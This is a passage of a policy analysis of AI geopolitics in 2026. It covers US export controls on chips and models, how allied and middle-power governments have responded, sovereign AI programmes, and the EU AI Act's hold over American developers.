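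The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures gives this concern some support. But that phrase is much vaguer than the faults the FAA lists when it downgrades an aviation regulator, and a minister could not tell from it which law to change.

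In these five countries, buyers with an American parent company do not need a licence if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia gets the same chips without one. This makes the rule look like protection for American business, a suspicion that also damaged CoCom. The exemption may still be sensible if American companies are easier for Washington to supervise.

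The rule gives operators of data centres abroad a continuing duty, similar to a safety standard, to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on indirect owners. The same checks could help identify criminals who rent chips for cyberattacks, but they are easy to do badly, as the experiment with anonymous shell companies showed. The duty falls on companies, so it does not directly test whether the Malaysian government accepts American authority. That will depend on whether Malaysian officials help to enforce the rule or ignore violations, and the rule has been in force for barely two weeks.

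### How far this amounts to a safety regime

A safety rule should treat two users alike if they take the same precautions. By this test, most of the conditions the United States has set are not safety rules. Under the November rule, for example, a careful Chinese company faces a limit that a careless Brazilian company in the same data centre does not.

| American measure | What a foreign customer could do to get or keep access | Did it ask users for a safety practice? |
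|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework | Meet security standards, or have its government sign an agreement | Yes, on the security of chips and weights, but the government never enforced it |
| Bargain with the Emirates | Drop Chinese suppliers, prevent resale and invest in America | In part |
| AI Exports Program | Buy American chips and models together | No |
| Order of June 2026 | Nothing | No |
| Request about British testing | Nothing | No, and it discouraged one |
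| Chip rule of November 2026 | Check who its own customers are and limit service to Chinese companies | In part, for another purpose |

The United States has not asked foreign users to contain their AI agents, report accidents or refuse to run models that fail a test, so a customer could obey every American rule and still use AI carelessly. Controlling access may still make AI safer. If fewer companies have enough chips to train frontier models, fewer of them can lose control of one, and governments have fewer developers to watch. A safety regime would also need many of the same systems for tracking chips and identifying customers.

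American actions since 2025 are therefore better evidence about the provider than about its customers. They show little about free-riding, since Washington has hardly asked other states to contribute to safety. Chip smuggling is defection, but from a rule meant to hold back a rival. Customers have learned that the terms change often. The Framework lasted four months before the administration abandoned it, the June order lasted less than three weeks, and the request about British testing ended in a reversal. Each change restored some access, so customers had reason to welcome it. But a government that wants to build a data centre must plan several years ahead, and the provider could restrict access again in that time.

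### China's controls on its own models

Governments that turn to Chinese models to avoid this uncertainty depend on the Chinese government's decisions instead. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. These rules deal largely with content and do not apply to services offered only abroad. China has also restricted the export of some AI technologies since 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

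Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers* that both the American and Chinese governments are tightening their control over frontier models. Much less is publicly known about how China decides which models its companies may release. As of 4 November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, China had not stopped its companies from releasing the weights of their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that this could change if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

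A Chinese ban on new open-weight releases would hurt customers more slowly than the American order did. A ministry running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips would lose nothing on the first day. But the model was already 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, and that lag would grow to 458 days after a year without a better open model. The ministry could reduce the lag by switching to later American open-weight models, if companies such as Amazon kept releasing them and Washington allowed it.

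## How dependent states have responded

Three days after the American order of 12 June 2026 closed Anthropic's two best models to everyone, G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. By the end of the month, the European Union and several European governments had nevertheless signed an American-led pact on AI supply chains. A government risks almost nothing by issuing a warning, so its signatures, budgets and enforced laws are better evidence of what it will put up with. So far, these show governments moving closer to the United States while trying to reduce the harm from the next shutdown.

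### Bargaining for access

At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, delegates raised the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the American ban. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, report that the delegates spoke mainly to Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, and that the partners could have been either countries or companies. If France were a partner, its government could decide which French hospitals and banks used the models, but if the partners were companies, Washington would choose them one by one.

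The case for the scheme was mostly about defence. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Arab News) reports that wider access would have let G7 countries use the models to strengthen their networks against rivals such as China. It also quotes a White House official who promised allies only an open line of communication. No published account mentions anything partners would have had to do in return. Washington could have asked for incident reports or controls on AI agents when its allies most wanted something from it, but there is no sign that it did.

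At a closed lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Canada supported the coalition but that the lunch produced no binding commitments. iTnews reports in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* that the G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI.

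Allies regained access two weeks later because Lutnick lifted the order, not because they had met any requirements. Mythos 5 remained restricted. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU hoped to get access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for organisations that repair software weaknesses, and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also reports that the EU had sent a delegation to Washington to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity.

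Companies did get a "trusted partner" programme, which lets them use the most advanced models before the public can, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about it. In mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December there was no public sign that any ally had won a guarantee.

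Governments joined the supply-chain pact, Pax Silica, much more readily. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and other inputs that AI needs. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India in February and the Europeans in late June. In August the State Department also started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

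The Europeans probably signed the pact because it required little of them and offered them something, although the June order was still in force and their signatures might look like submission. The pact deals with supply rather than safety, and European firms that make chip equipment gain from an organised market. It is shallow in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom use for treaties, and a long list of members is little evidence of whether they would accept inspectors. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were deciding to join the pact, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

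Officials also objected to how Washington makes its rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". His country had already accepted American terms to get chips. It may therefore comply as long as it gets them, even if it does not think the procedure was fair.

### National programmes

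Most large economies now have a budget for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks these programmes in its Sovereign AI Index. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the index's April 2026 findings. The Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. About 70 per cent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Only a few countries have the computers, data, people and money to build competitive frontier models, and most of the others adapt open-weight models to local needs.

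Most of the programmes below come from Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison, and the later figures for Europe and Japan come from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

| Government | What it is paying for | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models and a very large data-centre campus, within about $148 billion of AI investment since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions |
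| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state company with more than $100 billion planned | American rules on the technology it uses |
| European Union | Up to seven "gigafactories" for AI, with up to €10 billion of public money | Imported chips, run on expensive electricity |
| India | Models trained on Indian languages, and a supercomputer financed by the Emirates | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | Noetra, a project to build models for robots and industry | About 27,500 Nvidia chips |
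| Britain | Twenty times its public computing capacity by 2030, model testing and a national open-weight model | Access to American frontier models |
| Kenya | A data-centre campus that runs on geothermal power | Foreign platforms and hardware |

The amounts are large for governments but small for the industry. Brookings estimates that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Europe's gigafactories would cost about €30 billion over several years, roughly 5 per cent of that amount, if private investors contribute the hoped-for €20 billion. Britain's main public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

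CNAS concludes that national data centres built to escape American cloud companies mostly shift a country's dependence to another layer of American technology. That is true, but a country that runs open-weight models on its own chips risks a gradual decline in its AI capability rather than a sudden loss of it. This gives it more time, which may be the most a country of Kenya's size can achieve.

The same spending changes what a provider can demand. A government with a working substitute for a hosted model has less reason to obey the rules attached to that model, but it now needs replacement chips and so has more reason to obey the rules attached to chips. National programmes may therefore weaken American authority over how governments use models while leaving American control of data-centre equipment almost intact.

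### Chinese models as insurance

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. They also recommend practising the switch regularly and storing the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service. They estimate that running such models for a government's most sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K3 fits in the memory of 18 H100s, but its developer recommends at least 64 processors to serve it.

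American companies also use Chinese open-weight models, either as the same hedge or simply because of the price. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The committee chairmen behind the report consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

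The dispute had begun in July, when reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted two public protests. One was a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and the other was a joint statement whose signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The leading developers of closed models did not sign the statement, and two of them were lobbying for restrictions.

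If Washington restricted these models and pressed its allies to follow, the United States could control both a dependent state's main supplier and its backup. Weights already on the state's own machines would keep working, but local cloud companies might refuse to serve them for fear of losing American chips. Washington would also have trouble persuading Kenya that a Chinese model is too dangerous for a tax office while well-known American companies build products on it.

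Southeast Asian governments have their own reason to keep technology from both powers. Hass (2025) argues that balancing between the two will be uncomfortable but safer than seeming to belong exclusively to either. He also wants these governments to warn each power that capricious decisions will discourage long-term investment in its technology.

A country that switches to Kimi K3 can still keep records of its users, limit suspicious requests and report accidents, so switching does not by itself break a safety rule. The July letter pointed out that most people will use a model this large through a specialised cloud company, where such controls are possible. But the developer of a hosted American model does much of this work, whereas a downloaded model needs someone local to do it. A government that hedges without hiring anyone to watch for misuse becomes a free-rider, even if unintentionally.

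### Pooling what they have

Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to work on compatible standards, so that each can recognise the other's good practice, and to exchange information about the abilities and risks of frontier models. They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They promise only to "explore" joint testing and staff exchanges, and they announce no shared computers or models.

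The partnership is still useful, and neither provider state had to demand it. But it gives Britain and Canada no more access to unreleased American models than they had before. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had also signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in September, but signing it commits him to much less than a budget would.

Larger schemes are still only proposals, and they differ on what middle powers should pursue. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think these countries can compete, and even lead, in integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies. In an interview published by Reed, Anton Leicht also proposes that allied democracies build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. Liu (2026),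 in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favors small partnerships based on complementary strengths over unattainable independence.

Brookings offers the most detailed plan, called "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computers and testing, and each would control its own applications. They would keep buying American technology and use Chinese open-weight models where these were safe and cheap. They would cooperate with Pax Silica on supply chains but build some capacity outside it, so that losing one supplier would never force them into political obedience.

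The plan concentrates on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways. American platforms are less established there than in offices, and regulators may reject a Chinese controller whatever its price. A first project could grow out of Noetra, which has 44 investors, and governments could support it by promising to buy its products. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small share of their purchases would exceed the €10 billion of public money for the gigafactories. The European aircraft maker Airbus had orders, money and one company responsible for delivery, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on standards and had no product that any single party had to deliver.

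The coalition would need some authority over its own members. Those that contributed money, technology, energy or data would get access in proportion, and major decisions would need a supermajority so that no member could dominate or block the rest. Members could work with American and Chinese firms but could not divert shared assets. This is a club in Nordhaus's sense because it withholds benefits from countries that do not contribute. A poor country with little to contribute might therefore end up as dependent on the coalition as it had been on Washington.

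Brookings also acknowledges that the coalition would need several hundred billion dollars, far more than the tens of billions available from existing European and national programmes, and that new common borrowing by the EU would face legal and political obstacles. Washington might respond by attaching conditions to chip licences or using military alliances to discourage members. Noetra aims to produce a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030, using Nvidia chips throughout.

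### Four possible futures

How useful these responses will be depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The responses in the table are inferences from these two variables.

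| Carnegie's scenario | Progress | Gap | Responses that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the United States needs, and trade it for access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for a better tier, and keep a reserve model for essential services |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt new models quickly, with local computers and staff who can contain them |
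| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Buy cheaply from several suppliers, and specialise in good uses |

A provider state has the most power in Chokepoint World, where one or a few companies have systems that nobody can copy, the American lead in chips keeps growing, and security agencies want to limit who uses the best models. A Chinese substitute is then little help to a dependent state. Where the gap between the best models and their substitutes is small, threatening to withdraw a model gives a provider no leverage, so it has to rely on chips or persuasion to influence safety.

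The present does not fit neatly into one row. Progress is fast, and for ordinary office work the best open-weight models are close enough to the frontier that a government could switch to them without much loss. In cybersecurity the gap is wider and access is already tiered, as the restrictions on Mythos 5 showed. A finance ministry could therefore face Transform or Die while the agency that defends its networks faces Chokepoint World.

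Winter-Levy and two co-authors conclude that a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. If the gap is large, the United States has reason to restrict its models but will hesitate to cut off a country whose machines or materials American industry needs. If the gap is small, models are easy to replace, but everyone still needs chips to run them, so a country that supplies the chip industry keeps its income and bargaining power. A country at a chokepoint therefore does not have to guess which future will arrive.

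Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, among other approaches, but few countries can. Carnegie cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a success, though it took decades to mature. The Netherlands has lithography machines and South Korea has the fast memory that AI chips need, but Kenya has no comparable product to withhold.

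Brookings disagrees with Carnegie about what to do with such a position. It lists the optics, materials, memory and machines that the American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises these countries not to use them to apply pressure, since that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. In Forethought's version of the bargain, middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China and secure continued access in return, though Forethought admits that Britain, for one, would have little recourse if Washington broke its side. Farrell and Newman's argument supports Brookings, because once a country has used a chokepoint, its customers have a reason to develop alternatives, and American customers have the money to do so. A country is therefore probably best protected by leverage that is widely known but left unmentioned.

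Dependent states' leverage has mixed effects on a safety regime, as the earlier compliance formula shows. In the earlier example, a state gave up 2 by complying and got 1.7 in return, because it depended heavily on an erratic provider (L = 6, r = 0.6, q = 0.5). If that state acquires a chokepoint and its chance of arbitrary loss (r) falls to 0.2, the return rises to 2.9, so it complies. But a provider that is afraid to cut off an innocent partner will also hesitate to punish a guilty one. If q falls to 0.2 as well, the return is only about 1.5, and the state breaks the rule. An independent panel might help by making unjustified cut-offs rarer without also reducing justified ones.

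Keeping a choice between the United States and China is most valuable when substitutes are close to the frontier. If AI progress were slow, the Brookings coalition would also have time to finish its work. In Chokepoint World, the coalition's first general model would arrive after two more years of rapid progress, and the choice it had preserved would be between one excellent supplier and several poor ones. The coalition's emphasis on factories and power grids reduces this risk somewhat, because a hospital that needs a reliable system under local law may not need the most capable model in the world.

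### Has a provider's demand changed a safety practice?

The clearest direct case is the deal of 23 November 2026, in which the United States agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 will go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American companies' data centres in the country. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and American officials will monitor compliance continuously, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The department compares these terms with those of earlier deals in the region, such as the one with the Emirates.

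Checking customers and guarding data centres are real safety practices, and Qatar's operators have to adopt them because the provider requires it. This makes the deal better evidence than anything the G7 talks produced, but it is still evidence only of a promise. The agreement was twelve days old on 5 December, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether QAI will turn away a suspicious customer who pays well. American companies will hold two-thirds of the chips, and Washington can supervise those companies without relying on Qatari officials.

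Qatar's reasons for accepting customer checks are also easy to guess. The chips are worth tens of billions of dollars, and the country had agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership that the department values at $1.2 trillion or more. Qatar may have accepted the checks to get these benefits, even if it doesn't believe in them.

We have found no equally clear case of a government changing how it contains AI agents, tests models or reports accidents because a provider insisted. This is probably because neither provider has insisted, so we can't tell from the record whether dependent states would refuse a broader safety rule.

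### European rules for American developers

The EU has no company at the frontier and imports its AI chips, yet it makes safety rules for the companies that supply it. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Biden administration's export controls.

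From August 2026 the Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model for evaluation and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. These powers are too new to have much of a record.

American developers began to adjust before the Commission could fine them. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the law. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. Self-interest explains most of this, since signing makes it easier to prove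 compliance, but the companies at least had a chance to comment before the rules applied to them.

The EU's testing rules reverse the expected hierarchy, because a dependent bloc gives instructions and firms in the provider state follow them. The EU can do this because it controls entry to a market of about 450 million people, even though it has no chokepoint in AI. A developer complies if its European profits exceed the cost of the rules. Other states also benefit, because a developer that tests a model for European regulators usually sells the same model in countries such as Kenya, which get a safer product without passing a law.

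Few dependent states could copy this. A developer faced with costly Kenyan rules could leave Kenya and hardly notice the lost sales. South Korea is a much larger market, and its AI law, in force since January 2026, requires big foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. An American laboratory may well comply, but not because it fears the fine.

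Brookings doubts that even Europe's rules amount to much power. It grants that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The June order supports this view, because European law can keep a model out of Europe but cannot make anyone supply one. Regulators' right to examine every model on the European market doesn't help them if Washington keeps a model in the United States. Rose and colleagues reported during the G7 summit that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos just to study its implications.

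The American government has not accepted European authority either, and Axios notes that it rejects Europe's AI rules. The EU therefore has power over American companies but not over the state that licenses their exports. Hierarchy in the strict sense is a relation between states, and here the EU and the United States have authority over different things. The EU can set conditions on how developers test what they sell in Europe, while the American government decides whether they may sell it there.

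Washington could offer Europe reliable access in return for weaker rules. Regnier ruled this out in July, saying "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". But the Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, after complaints from both European and American companies. If it softened the duties on frontier developers while asking for Mythos, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had changed its mind about safety or weakened the rules to get access.
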